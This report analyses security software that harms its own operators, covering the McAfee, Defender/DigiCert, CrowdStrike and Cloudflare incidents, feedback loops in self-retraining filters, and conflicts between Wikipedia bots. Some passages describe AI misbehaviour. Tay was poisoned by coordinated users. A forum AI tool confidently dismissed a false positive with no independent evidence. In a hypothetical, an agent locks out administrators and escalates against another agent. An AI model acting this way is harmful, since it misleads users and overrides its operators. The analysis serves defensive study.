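The signature had passed McAfee's tests. In a note to customers, quoted in Dark Reading's *Crippling McAfee Virus Update Could Have Long-Term Fallout* (2010), the company admitted that those tests had not covered Windows XP Service Pack 3 together with version 8.7 of its program, although this version of Windows was very common. According to Jason's notes from the question session, this may have been because an engineer with about 15 years' experience had changed the test computers to match those of a government defence customer, and nobody had changed them back. If that is right,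 the test laboratory, not the antivirus program, had been moved to a new use.

By default, the business version of the program did not scan running processes when it started up. McAfee told The Register's *Rogue McAfee update strikes police, hospitals and Intel* (2010) that the only corporations affected were those that had turned on this check for extra protection.

McAfee's program did not learn from data. As with Defender, its behaviour changed only when the vendor issued a new rule. There was an adversary, since somebody had written the virus, but nobody tricked McAfee into the error. Criminals exploited the mistake afterwards by pushing fake security software into the search results for people looking for a cure. The case is strong evidence for two other elements of the pattern, authority to act without approval and harm that operators cannot promptly stop. In the CrowdStrike crash of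 July 2024, a faulty update made the security program itself crash Windows, whereas McAfee's program ran correctly but applied a bad rule.

### Defender and DigiCert, April and May 2026

The break-in at DigiCert that prompted the faulty Defender rule began on 2 April 2026. The attacker sent a malicious file disguised as a screenshot through the customer chat, and it infected two computers, according to SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revokes Certificates After Support Portal Hack*. DigiCert found one of them the next day but the other only on 14 April. heise's *After malware attack* reports that one computer had no CrowdStrike sensor and that the attacker was active on it for ten days.

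From there the attacker got into DigiCert's support portal and collected codes that customers use to obtain code-signing certificates, which Windows uses to identify a program's publisher. The attacker used 27 of these certificates, some to make a data-stealing program called Zhong Stealer look legitimate. By 17 April, DigiCert had revoked all 27 and, as a precaution, 33 others.

The rule that Microsoft added on 30 April, for malware it named Cerdigent, was meant to catch certificates like the stolen ones, but it wrongly matched two root certificates. Windows trusts an ordinary certificate because it can trace it, through a chain of other certificates, to a root that it already holds. Deleting a root therefore withdraws trust from every website and program whose certificate depends on it. Defender removed the basis for trusting a large number of good certificates in order to catch a few dozen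 that DigiCert had already revoked 13 days earlier. A new rule could still help, because revocation does not remove malware from a computer, but the urgent work was already done.

Most organisations seem to have seen the alerts only from about 04:00 UTC on 3 May, according to Patch Day Alert's *Cerdigent was a false positive. Check what Defender actually removed*. That would fit a later release of the faulty rule, though accounts of the timing differ slightly. Later that morning, an administrator posted a log on Microsoft's support forum, in *'Cerdigent' high-severity malware was detected* (Hussain, 2026). The log showed Defender, running under Windows' own system account, deleting both roots and recording the action as a successful quarantine.

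Hussain asked why this had happened. Within 20 seconds, the forum's AI answering tool replied that the behaviour was expected, that Defender had dealt with a Trojan, and that no further action was needed on the computer. The answer was fluent and correctly explained why malware tampers with certificates, but it was worthless as a check because its only evidence of malware was Defender's own verdict. About 45 minutes later, another user compared one certificate's fingerprint with the list on DigiCert's website, found that they matched, and concluded that the detection was a false positive. A Microsoft moderator agreed the next day.

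People on a second thread, *Trojan:Win32/Cerdigent.A!dha* (Sandlund, 2026), used different evidence. One administrator ran two other security services alongside Defender and noticed that neither had raised an alarm, although all three usually did in genuine cases. This was a manual version of the independent second check in the base-rate calculation. Another user thought Microsoft was deliberately removing root certificates that criminals were exploiting, and linked to a public discussion of the DigiCert break-in. That was wrong, but understandable so soon after the theft.

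By 15:15 UTC that day, a volunteer moderator was telling people that a new update had fixed the problem. Notebookcheck reported that some users still saw the alert on a later version. Administrators who restricted updates had to check by hand that the certificates were back. Patch Day Alert warned that the damage could also appear later, because Windows keeps a temporary record of certificates it has already checked and can keep working for days without the root certificate.

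The Defender case involved slightly more adaptation than McAfee's, because Microsoft wrote the rule in response to one attacker's latest move. But people at Microsoft did the adapting, and nothing in the public record suggests that copies of Defender learned the mistake from their own data. There is also no sign that the attacker wanted Defender to treat DigiCert's root certificates as a threat. An attacker who noticed that stealing certificates could have this effect might try to cause it deliberately in future.

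### Weighing a false alarm against a missed attack

The DigiCert incident involved both kinds of error. Too little detection on one of DigiCert's computers led to the theft of certificates that criminals used against other people, while detection on Microsoft's customers' computers was too sensitive. Tuning the software to reduce one kind of error usually increases the other.

Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is right, *L* the loss if the software ignores a real attack, and *C* the loss if it acts against something harmless. Acting is worthwhile if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. If *p* is 9%, the loss from a missed attack has to be about ten times the loss from a mistaken response. Blocking an email attachment from a stranger easily meets this condition, because the recipient can ask for it back, but blocking a file that the computer needs to start might not.

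The right *p* for the same detection can also vary greatly with the information available. Each copy of McAfee's program treated svchost.exe matching a virus signature like any other detection. Somebody who could see 8,000 computers reporting the match in the same long-installed file, shortly after a new signature file arrived, would have had good reason to suspect the signature. A fast-spreading virus might produce a similar pattern of reports, but it would be unlikely to start at the moment of the update and affect only computers that had received it.

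At first, a false positive harms the vendor's customers rather than the people who write the detection rules. In a comment below the Krebs article, Al Huger, who worked for another antivirus vendor, wrote that everyone wants more aggressive detection to cope with fast-spreading malware and that false positives like McAfee's are the downside. That is fair, but a vendor usually hears about a missed attack from one customer at a time, while a false positive on a system file reaches thousands of customers on the same morning. McAfee offered to pay home users' reasonable repair costs, but it did not offer to pay for a hospital's postponed operations.

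*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from Axelsson's problem, that acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring signals makes the detector useless, and proposes setting a waiting time before the software responds. The wait should depend on what the software is about to act on. Whoever controls a false root certificate can impersonate almost any website, so waiting a week to respond to one would be reckless. But the user who settled the question on Microsoft's forum needed only a fingerprint and a public web page, and had an answer 45 minutes after Hussain asked.

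## How one update reaches every machine and how it is withdrawn

Security vendors must weigh waiting against acting when they decide how long to test each update. The maker of a word processor can test a new version for months and lose little, but a security vendor that does so leaves its customers open to attacks it already knows how to recognise. CISA's *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), a guide from the US government's cybersecurity agency, adds that attackers analyse published fixes to find the flaw each one repairs, then target customers who have not installed the fix.

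Vendors tend to release program updates more slowly than detection rules. Microsoft's *Use safe deployment practices to safeguard and manage your environment* describes monthly program updates for Defender, released after weeks of testing. New detection rules can come several times a day, and Microsoft considers it impossible to put them through the same process.

CrowdStrike, a US security company, worked in a similar way. New versions of its sensor, the program that runs on customers' computers, went first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But detection content went to every customer at once, 10 to 12 times a day. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, explained at a hearing in September 2024 that this was because CrowdStrike had not treated the content as code, since it held only configuration information (House Committee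 on Homeland Security, *An Outage Strikes*, 2025). However, the sensor had to read that information, and one file it could not read properly was enough to crash it.

### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a template to its sensor for detecting new attacks that abuse named pipes, which are channels that Windows programs use to exchange data. Analysts could fill in the template's fields to describe a suspicious pattern, and the sensor would look for it without any change to its code. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the template defined 21 fields, but the code that collected data from the computer supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

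Nobody noticed the missing value because the testers and the analysts who wrote the first real forms had all put a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look the value up.

On 19 July, analysts issued two more forms, one with a specific pattern in the 21st field. An automatic validator checked both against the definition, which allowed 21 fields, and passed them. It could not have caught the mistake, because the definition was one side of the mismatch. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives three reasons for releasing the forms, which are a successful stress test in March, trust in the validator, and the good record of earlier forms. None of this evidence involved the 21st field.

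CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC. The next time Windows reported activity of the relevant kind, the sensor tried to read a 21st value, past the end of the list, and crashed. Part of the sensor ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault brings down the whole computer. That part also started early, to catch malware that starts before other programs, so many machines crashed each time they restarted.

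CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27, after 78 minutes, and machines that came online later were safe. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that 8.5 million devices had crashed. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled operations, and some emergency call centres stopped working. Parametrix, an insurance company, estimated the losses at $5.4 billion.

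Withdrawing the file did not repair computers already caught in the restart loop, as heise online's *One year after the Crowdstrike disaster* points out. At first, somebody had to restart each one by hand, delete the file and restart it again. CrowdStrike later supplied a USB stick that removed the file, and from 22 July it introduced automated repairs. By 29 July the number of sensors online was about 99% of what it had been the week before the update. This number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was close to complete after ten days.

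### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, and one of its services scores how likely each request is to come from a bot. Customers write their own rules about which scores to block. A machine-learning model produces the scores, and it depends on a file listing its features, the traits of a request that it uses. Cloudflare regenerated this file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network so that the model could keep up with attackers' changing tactics.

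The fault began when engineers changed a database's permissions to give finer control over who could run what, Cloudflare (2025) explained the same day. The program that made the feature file queried the database for a list of columns without specifying which of two sets of tables to use. Before the change, it had access to only one set. Afterwards it had access to both, and the file filled up with duplicates. The model normally used about 60 features, but the new file exceeded the fixed limit of 200 in the software that handled traffic.

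Cloudflare was running two versions of that software. The newer one could not handle an oversized file and crashed, so visitors got an error page. The older one kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so Cloudflare blocked human visitors too for customers who had told it to block bots.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | First errors on customers' sites |
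| 11:32 | Staff start to investigate |
| 13:05 | Staff route two internal services around the fault, which reduces the damage |
| 13:37 | Staff are confident that the feature file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | Staff stop the production of new files and successfully test an old one |
| 14:30 | Most traffic flows normally |
| 17:06 | All services work again |

Once the staff had tested the old file, it took six minutes to bring most traffic back. Finding the cause had taken about two hours, partly because they suspected an attack. They were already worried about a recent series of very large attacks, and Cloudflare's status page went down at the same time, although it ran on another company's equipment. The fault was also harder to recognise because it came and went. Engineers were cautiously changing the database one part at a time, so every five minutes the file could come from a changed part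 or an unchanged one. *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), from Cisco's network-monitoring service ThousandEyes, describes how a test might succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45.

The defences also hindered the repair. Customers who were not already logged in could not reach their Cloudflare settings, because the login page used Cloudflare's own test for telling people from bots, and that test was down. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) admits that the company's security systems also kept its engineers from the tools they needed.

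Some Cloudflare customers redirected visitors straight to their own servers. ThousandEyes saw the first of them do this at about 11:48, when Cloudflare acknowledged the problem. The customers' sites came back, but without the bot filter or Cloudflare's other protections, and some stayed that way for more than a day. Krebs on Security (2025) suggested that firms ask who had approved such changes and whether anyone had a plan to reverse them.

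### Why this was not an attack on the owner

CrowdStrike's sensor and the newer Cloudflare software both failed before they could determine whether anyone was a threat. The sensor crashed while reading an update meant to collect information about possible attack techniques.

The older Cloudflare software comes closer to the pattern. It mistakenly gave every visitor a score of zero, and customers' rules then blocked visitors without anyone's approval. But it did not single anyone out, since real bots got the same score as everybody else, and customers who did not use the scores saw no effect. A system that had learned to treat its own side as hostile would probably pick out particular users or machines, and keep doing so after staff had replaced the faulty file. As with McAfee's faulty signature, identical failures on the machines that received the same file point to a bad update.

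So these outages are weak evidence for the full pattern. Neither involved a new use or harm caused by an adversary, although adversaries were the reason for the hurry. The Cloudflare model's inputs changed automatically, but nothing suggests that it had learned the wrong thing. Both outages did, like McAfee's update, cause harm that the operators could not quickly stop.

### Staged release

In a staged release, a vendor first installs an update on its own machines, then on a small group of customers' machines (often called a canary group), and then on larger and larger groups. Between stages it checks for crashes, errors and jumps in the number of detections. CISA recommends automatically halting the release if something goes wrong. CrowdStrike now releases detection content in stages, and Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) requires security vendors in the company's partner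 programme to release updates gradually.

A staged release would almost certainly have prevented the CrowdStrike outage. Machines crashed soon after receiving the file, and the crashes were obvious, so installing it first on CrowdStrike's own computers would have exposed the fault before it reached any customer. Even if the company had skipped that step and started with 1% of the machines that eventually crashed, 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

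The mismatch between 20 and 21 fields had already passed through a staged release of CrowdStrike's sensor in February. No machine crashed then, because no form yet used the 21st field. A staged release catches only faults that appear during the release, so a dormant fault can pass through every stage.

A gradual release also catches only the problems that the vendor measures. Microsoft says it releases Defender's daily rules gradually too, starting with internal devices, yet the rule that removed DigiCert's certificates still reached customers. A missing certificate doesn't crash a computer, and its effects may take days to appear.

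Staging would have been harder to arrange at Cloudflare, where the file was remade every five minutes. If checking one stage takes 15 minutes, three newer files will be ready before the first has passed, so the company has to make the file less often or let several versions circulate at once. Cloudflare already released its software in stages, and its December plan extended this to configuration, the settings and data files that control how the software behaves. Cloudflare (2026) reported on 1 May that the work was complete and that a file like November's would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected the fault.

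### Rollback

Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, can happen on the vendor's servers and on the customer's machine. CrowdStrike quickly rolled back only its servers, because the sensor could not download a corrected file while the computer was crashing. Similarly, McAfee's central tool could not reach machines that had lost their network connection.

A machine can repair itself only if something on it still works after the security program has failed. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* describes a sensor that detects repeated crashes and switches the computer to safe mode. Windows 11 has a recovery feature that can download a fix even if the computer cannot start normally. It is on by default for home users, but administrators decide whether to enable it on business computers.

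Eric Swalwell, a member of Congress, told the hearing that Symantec, another antivirus company, had released an update in 2007 that also crashed Windows. Symantec then built an automatic rollback, began releasing updates in increments, and moved code out of the kernel. Swalwell asked whether CrowdStrike had considered that case when it designed its own process.

Moving code out of the kernel limits the damage, because a fault then usually stops one program rather than the whole computer. Defender's daily rules already apply only to parts that run outside the kernel, and Microsoft has been developing a way for other vendors to do more of their work there. Meyers objected that a security program needs kernel access to see what is happening on the machine and to stop intruders from switching it off, which some criminal groups regularly try to do. Losing that access is a real drawback, but it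 is a better argument for keeping part of the program in the kernel than for letting that part read new content 10 times a day without a trial run.

Cloudflare could still reach its machines, so a rollback could work once staff knew what to roll back. An automatic rollback compares errors before and after a change and reverses the change if they rise, even if no one knows the cause yet. Cloudflare has also changed its traffic software to keep the last good file when it receives one it cannot read. If there is no good file, the software lets traffic through without a reliable bot score. In November, that would have kept the websites up but let in some bots. Letting traffic through would be more dangerous in software that checks passwords, where admitting everyone may be worse than an outage.

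Rollback is safest for a data file, which the vendor can replace without changing anything else. Much more can go wrong when other settings have changed since the update, as at Knight Capital, where removing new code activated old code.

### A global off switch

An off switch disables a feature everywhere at once. If Cloudflare's staff had been able to turn off bot scoring separately and let traffic pass, they could have restored most websites as soon as they suspected it was at fault, without first finding the error in the database. But they spent the first two hours looking elsewhere. In the CrowdStrike crash, a switch operated over the internet would have protected only machines that had not yet read the new content, as withdrawing the file did.

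After the November outage, Cloudflare planned to add more such switches. On 5 December 2025, before it had finished, an existing switch caused another outage. Cloudflare was hurrying to protect customers against a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites (Cloudflare, 2025). To inspect larger requests for signs of an attack, it began gradually increasing how much of each request its software held in memory. An internal testing tool could not handle the new size, and since nobody needed the tool just then, staff turned it off through a system that reached every server within seconds.

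Cloudflare staff had used the switch before and followed the standard procedure, but they had never applied it to a rule that starts another set of rules. The older traffic software skipped the rule correctly, then tried to read its missing results and returned errors. For about 25 minutes, this affected customers who accounted for 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare handles. Staff declared an incident three minutes after the change, prompted by automated alerts, and reversed the change at 09:11.

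An off switch is therefore another update that reaches every machine, and it is usually less tested because people use it rarely and in a hurry. It needs a trial on a few machines first, unless the harm is already so widespread that a failed switch could hardly make it worse. The people who need the switch must also be able to reach it. Cloudflare has since set up backup access to 18 important internal services, and on 7 April 2026 it held an emergency drill with more than 200 staff.

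### The price of slower protection

CrowdStrike's customers can now take detection content early, at general release, or later, or refuse it. Meyers told the hearing that those who wait risk not having the latest information about threats. CrowdStrike cannot override a customer's choice, even for an urgent update.

The cost of that waiting is hard to estimate, but the hearing allows a rough calculation. Meyers said that CrowdStrike had released 10 to 12 content updates a day for more than a decade, which makes about 40,000, and knew of only one that had failed in this way. If the loss was $5.4 billion and slower release would have prevented all of it, slowing down every update was worthwhile as long as the delay cost all customers together less than about $135,000 per update. An hour's delay to a routine update probably costs far less than that, but delaying a rule against an attack that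 is spreading through hospitals that morning could easily cost more.

The calculation rests on a single failure and one insurer's estimate, so it isn't enough to determine how long the wait should be. It does suggest that sending every update at the same speed, whether fast or slow, is a mistake. Cloudflare reached a similar view of its own network, writing that near-instant change is often useful but "rarely necessary". The cheapest precaution, loading the new file on a few of the company's own computers and waiting some minutes, would also have helped most at CrowdStrike. Waiting a day while customers try an update costs much more and protects mainly against faults that are slow to appear.

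Microsoft recommends a slow, staged approach for Defender customers that "prioritize availability over security", and its safe deployment advice allows them to update critical servers less often than other machines. This is sensible protection against a bad update, but it means that the servers an intruder would most like to reach may be among the last to receive a new rule.

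## How learning in use changes what the software does

People at McAfee and CrowdStrike issued the faulty updates and could withdraw them. Software that retrains while in use can change without anyone issuing an update, and its earlier decisions shape the data it trains on. For example, a mail filter blocks some messages, recipients report any spam among the rest, and the next version trains on their reports. If the filter had blocked different messages, recipients would have reported different ones, and the next version would have been slightly different.

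This is a feedback loop, and it can cause drift, a gradual change away from a system's tested behaviour. A more ordinary cause of drift is change in the outside world. When a firm opens an office abroad, its detector's record of normal logins goes out of date, and the obvious fix is to retrain it. Operators therefore can't avoid the risks of learning in use simply by switching it off.

### Why wrongful blocks go uncorrected

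Users regularly correct a spam filter for letting spam through, because they see the spam and can mark it, but they don't regularly correct it for blocking genuine mail. If the filter blocks a genuine invoice, the recipient doesn't know that the invoice exists, and the sender may take weeks to ask about it.

*Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007) describes this problem for spam filters whose users never check the mail marked as spam. The problem can cripple simple learning programs that change only when someone shows them a mistake.

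Retraining can make matters worse even when every record in the training data is correct. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with a small example, which is easiest to picture as a lender choosing applicants. Suppose every applicant would repay a loan. Nine in ten have a trait *x* = −1, and the rest have *x* = 1. The lender's model has one adjustable number, *θ*, which can be anywhere from 0 to a maximum *B*, and it accepts an applicant if *θx* is at least 0.

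If the lender could see how all the applicants would behave, training would minimise the average error

0.9 log(1 + e^*θ*) + 0.1 log(1 + e^−*θ*)

This loss rises with *θ*, so the best setting is 0, which accepts everybody. But if *θ* starts anywhere above 0, the lender accepts only applicants with *x* = 1. They all repay, so the first term drops out of the training loss, and what remains falls as *θ* rises. Training therefore pushes *θ* to its maximum, *B*, and the lender keeps rejecting nine in ten good applicants.

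The example is deliberately extreme. A model with a single number cannot represent the rule that everybody repays, whatever their *x*, and a richer model might avoid the problem. Still, the example shows that clean data are not enough if the software's own decisions determine which data exist.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose keeping rejected applicants in the training data. The lender knows these applicants' traits but not whether they would have repaid, so it sets lower and upper limits on the probability of repayment and trains against the worst case between them. For a common type of model, the error this method can add in one round of retraining has an upper bound. If the gap between the limits is the same for every applicant, the bound is proportional to the gap multiplied by the share of applicants rejected. In simulated lending, the method came close to retraining with complete information.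 A security team would find it hard to set realistic limits, because a team that is sure its blocked traffic is hostile will set them too close together.

### When blocked items count as hostile

The loop is more dangerous if the software records everything it blocks as a confirmed attack. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose a mail filter receives 10,000 harmless and 500 hostile messages a week. It catches all the hostile ones and wrongly blocks 5% of the harmless ones. It retrains every week, labelling all the messages it blocked as hostile. Some of the wrongly blocked messages are orders on a customer's standard form, so the filter learns that features of the form indicate an attack and blocks more messages like them. If the rate of wrongful blocks grows by 20% a week as a result, it reaches 5% × 1.2¹⁰, or about 31%, after ten weeks.

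| Week | Harmless messages blocked | "Hostile" messages in the filter's records | 5% sample of blocked mail | Harmless messages in the sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 500 (5%) | 1,000 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 1,244 (12%) | 1,744 | 87 | 62 |
| 10 | 3,096 (31%) | 3,596 | 180 | 155 |

Someone who looked only at the filter's records would see no false positives and attacks that had more than tripled in ten weeks, and might reasonably make the filter stricter. The last two columns show what would happen if staff checked a random 5% of the blocked messages. The first week's sample would contain only fifty messages, and half of them would be harmless.

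Steady growth of 20% is an assumption, and it could not last, because the rate would pass 100% in week 17. A real filter would probably slow down once it had blocked most of the mail that resembled its early mistakes. Whether a loop grows or dies out depends on how strongly each round affects the next. Valdrighi and colleagues start from an earlier theorem by Perdomo and colleagues, which covers software that changes the behaviour of the people it judges. Under certain conditions, each retraining multiplies the distance between any two versions of the model by at most *εβ*/*γ*. Here *ε* measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, *β* how strongly training responds to a change in the data, and *γ* how sharply the training error rises away from its minimum. If the ratio is below 1, repeated retraining settles on a stable model. But the theorem assumes that the operator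 learns the truth about every case, including the blocked ones, and a filter's operator usually does not.

Complaints about an adaptive system's mistakes help to correct it, but probably not enough. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2017) examines software that sends police to the areas where it predicts crime. Officers record the crimes they see there, and the software learns from those records, so it keeps sending police to the same areas whatever the true crime rate. In the paper's mathematical model, crimes reported by residents weakened this loop but could not remove it. A colleague who phones to ask about a missing email plays much the same role for an email filter as a resident who reports a burglary does for the policing software.

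### Letting some blocked items through

Stripe, a payments company, met a version of this loop in its fraud detection. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat, who worked at Stripe, describes how the company trained a model on nine months of payments and blocked any payment that scored above 50. A year later it trained a new model in the same way on newer data, and the new model was much worse. Manapat accepted that fraudsters change their methods but did not think this could explain so large a drop. The first model had been blocking fraud all year, and a blocked payment never gets the chance to turn out fraudulent, so much of the fraud was missing from the new model's training data.

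Stripe's model failed differently from the growing filter above. It got worse at detecting fraud, but there is no sign that it blocked more honest customers. The same remedy suits both failures. Stripe let through a random 5% of the payments it would have blocked and gave each one 20 times the normal weight in training, because each represented 20 such payments.

Manapat illustrated this with made-up figures. Of a million payments, 100,000 score above 50, and the company lets 5,000 of those through. If 4,000 of the 5,000 prove fraudulent, then about 80% of the payments the model blocks are fraudulent. That means about 20,000 of the 100,000 are honest, which the company could not otherwise have estimated.

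Letting fraud through costs money, so Manapat recommended releasing more payments near the threshold, where the model is least certain, and almost none with a score of 100. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) is about AI agents whose proposed actions must pass a learned gate. An action with a low score never runs, so nobody sees its result and the score never changes. The paper recommends running a sample of the suppressed actions at a rate that, unlike Manapat's, does not depend on the scores.

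Manapat's approach is cheaper and can still give unbiased estimates, provided that every payment has some chance of release and the company records that chance. For defensive software, though, a fixed sampling rate seems better. A filter that has trained on its own mistakes for months will give some harmless items very high scores, and sampling by uncertainty would hardly ever pick them. Releasing real malware is far worse than accepting a stolen card, but staff can avoid most of that risk by examining the sample in isolation instead of delivering it.

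Insurers have the opposite problem, because they investigate the claims that look most suspicious and never find out about fraud among the rest. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) compared this practice with choosing claims at random in proportion to their predicted chance of fraud. In simulations, always choosing the top claims could stop the model from ever learning the right pattern, while the partly random choice appeared to learn it. The results come from simulations, and the proposed conditions for success are a conjecture, but they support the same practical advice.

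### Tay, March 2016

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known system to go wrong by learning from the public. Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search unit launched it on 23 March 2016, according to *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016). Tay posted on Twitter in the style of a young American woman. Harvard D3's *TayTweets with Trolls* (2017) explains that Tay used people's replies to refine its model of conversation, and Tay's website told visitors that it got smarter the more they chatted with it.

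Some users set out to exploit this. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* quoted a Microsoft spokesperson who blamed a coordinated effort to make Tay respond inappropriately. Within hours, Tay was repeating offensive posts and then producing its own. International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* (2016) reported that Microsoft took Tay offline within 24 hours of its launch. The company apologised that Friday.

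Repeating a phrase requires no learning, so the posts Tay composed itself are better evidence that its conversations had changed it. Hostile users chose what it learned from, so the case is an early public example of poisoning. It is limited evidence for the full pattern, because Tay was not defensive software and could not lock anyone out, though it could embarrass its owner and insult strangers. Microsoft also stopped it easily because the offensive posts were public, whereas the mistakes of a mail filter that had learned incorrectly would be out of sight.

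### Mail filters in 2025 and 2026

Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, has had several widely reported filtering errors since early 2025, at least two of them caused by a machine-learning model. From 22 to 24 April 2025 the model marked genuine emails from Adobe as spam, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam*. On 25 April it began doing the same to messages from Gmail accounts. In a statement quoted in Digitpatrox's *Microsoft fixes Exchange Online bug flagging Gmail emails as spam*, Microsoft said the model had misjudged legitimate messages because they resembled those used in spam attacks.

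BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025) dates the repair to the beginning of May. PUPUWEB, a less established site, reports that Microsoft returned to an earlier version of the model on 1 May. If so, a newer version had probably introduced the error, and the most likely reason for a new version is retraining. Retraining alone would not make the error part of a self-reinforcing loop. Spammers imitate Adobe's emails because people trust them, so a model could confuse the copies with the originals without having trained on its own mistakes.

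On 5 February 2026, Exchange Online began quarantining legitimate emails as phishing, meaning messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Exchange Online quarantines legitimate emails mistakenly flagged as phishing* (2026) traces the error to an updated rule about web addresses. According to Microsoft, quoted in Ubirata Online's *Exchange Online flags legitimate emails as phishing*, the rule was intended "to identify more sophisticated spam and phishing email messages". As in the Defender error that followed the DigiCert theft, Microsoft changed a rule to keep up with attackers, and the change disrupted its own customers.

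Cyber Security News reported that in September 2025 Microsoft's anti-spam service was blocking safe web addresses nested inside other addresses. This error is harder to classify, because such a specific mistake suggests a rule, but Microsoft's description of an anti-spam detection mechanism would also fit a learned model.

On 24 January 2026, Gmail users saw wrongly sorted mail and spam warnings for almost five hours. Google's *Incident affecting Gmail* (2026) explains that a temporary fault in one component caused other parts of the system to retry their requests. The retries overloaded the spam checkers, which caused more failures and more retries. This feedback loop involved traffic rather than learning, and it ended after engineers added capacity and limited the retries.

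None of these explanations describes a filter that trained itself into an error. That is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because companies seldom publish what a model trained on, and a slow feedback loop would not cause the sudden jump in complaints that leads to an incident report. During the February error, Microsoft encouraged administrators to report wrongly blocked messages to help retrain its filters, according to Geo News' *Microsoft's email security update sparks global communication issues*. Administrators' reports give the filter corrections it would otherwise miss when it blocks a message, but only for messages that somebody went looking for.

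### Automated systems that undo each other's work

A system's data may also come from another automated system on the same side. Wikipedia has a large public record of such encounters, because volunteers run thousands of bots that correct links, remove vandalism and update notices. In *Even good bots fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017) counted how often editors reverted, or undid, each other's changes in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. Over those ten years, each bot on the English edition reverted other bots 105 times on average, compared with 3 times for humans reverting other humans. Some exchanges continued for years.

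Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that bots built with good intentions could end up continually reverting each other's edits. But they noted that bots make far more edits than people and that a smaller share of those edits are reverts. They also believed the conflict had ended by the time they published, because in 2013 Wikipedia began storing links between languages in a central database, which made most of the bots' work on those links unnecessary.

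Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, doubted that most of the reverts were conflicts. In March 2013, for example, a bot called Addbot was removing the old language links, a job Wikipedia's volunteers had approved in advance. It undid 146,614 edits by other bots in under three weeks, which looks like a conflict in the data.

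Bots also commonly reverse each other's edits when people disagree about a title. In 2009 one editor renamed the article on relations between Japan and the United States, and later that year another editor changed the name back. After each change, a different bot updated an old link to point directly to the current title. The second bot so reversed the first one's edit, although both did what their owners wanted.

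Geiger and Halfaker collected 561,936 reverts between bots in articles in seven language editions, up to the end of 2016. In 94% of cases the reverted bot never responded, and the median delay before a revert was 62 days. They put genuine conflict at no more than 4% of the total, and probably about 0.5%. Part of the difference from the earlier study comes from the years covered, since only their data include the large clean-up of 2013. But they also examined cases that the earlier researchers had described to journalists as fights, and found that these too were routine maintenance.

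A few of the fights between bots were real. In July 2016 CyberBot II was supposed to add archived copies to references with dead links, but a bug made it delete part of the reference. AnomieBOT repaired the damage, and CyberBot II deleted it again. They reverted each other 396 times across 15 pages, including 41 times in four days on one article. CyberBot II labelled its edits as rescued sources, the description its developer had written for them, so an investigator who trusted the labels would have blamed AnomieBOT. The developer switched CyberBot II off soon after other editors complained.

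RussBot and Cydebot undid each other's edits because of a person's oversight, not a fault in either program. An administrator set Cydebot to move articles about a games console into a renamed category but forgot to update the page that RussBot followed, so RussBot moved them back.

These bots did not learn, and their mistakes were unusually easy to fix because every Wikipedia edit is public and reversible and any administrator can block a bot. The cases are good evidence that two correct programs with inconsistent instructions can work against each other. They also suggest some caution about alarming counts of automated conflict. When a backup program restores a file that an antivirus program has removed, it might be doing its job, or the two programs might be undoing each other's work in an endless cycle.

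### ISACA's scenario of two agents

Unlike the Wikipedia bots, which had a common goal, the automated attackers and defenders that a company uses to test its security have opposite goals. Atish Dash, writing for ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and manage computer systems, describes a scenario in which this could get out of hand, but cites no incident in which it did.

The defending agent mistakes the company's end-of-quarter financial backup, a large and fast transfer of data, for theft and revokes the administrator's credentials. The attacking agent detects this and tries to keep its foothold in the network by guessing passwords, scanning for services and moving quickly between machines. The defender responds to this much noisier activity with more lockouts, and the exchange continues until ordinary staff cannot work.

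The opening is the most believable part, because administrators' normal work often resembles an intrusion and automatic lockouts already exist. The attacker's reaction needs more explanation. It would have reason to defend its foothold only if it had been using the revoked administrator's credentials or mistook the lockout for a move against itself. The company would also have to be running the exercise on systems its staff depend on, with no limit on what either agent could do. Dash proposes a circuit breaker as a limit, which would return control to people once an agent had revoked more than a set number of accounts in a given time.

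Of the pattern's six elements, the scenario has adaptation, since both agents change tactics during the exchange, and authority to act without approval. The adversary is one the company hired. Learning could prolong the harm after staff had stopped both agents. If the defender later retrained on its records of that day, which would show the backup as the start of an attack, the next quarter's backup would look more suspicious than the last.

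## How an adversary can turn a defence against its owner

The defending agent in ISACA's scenario mistook a backup for theft by accident, but an outsider might want to cause such a mistake. Automated responses depend on what the software observes, and much of that comes from people the operator does not control. If hostile-looking input reliably triggers an action, anyone who can supply that input can trigger the action.

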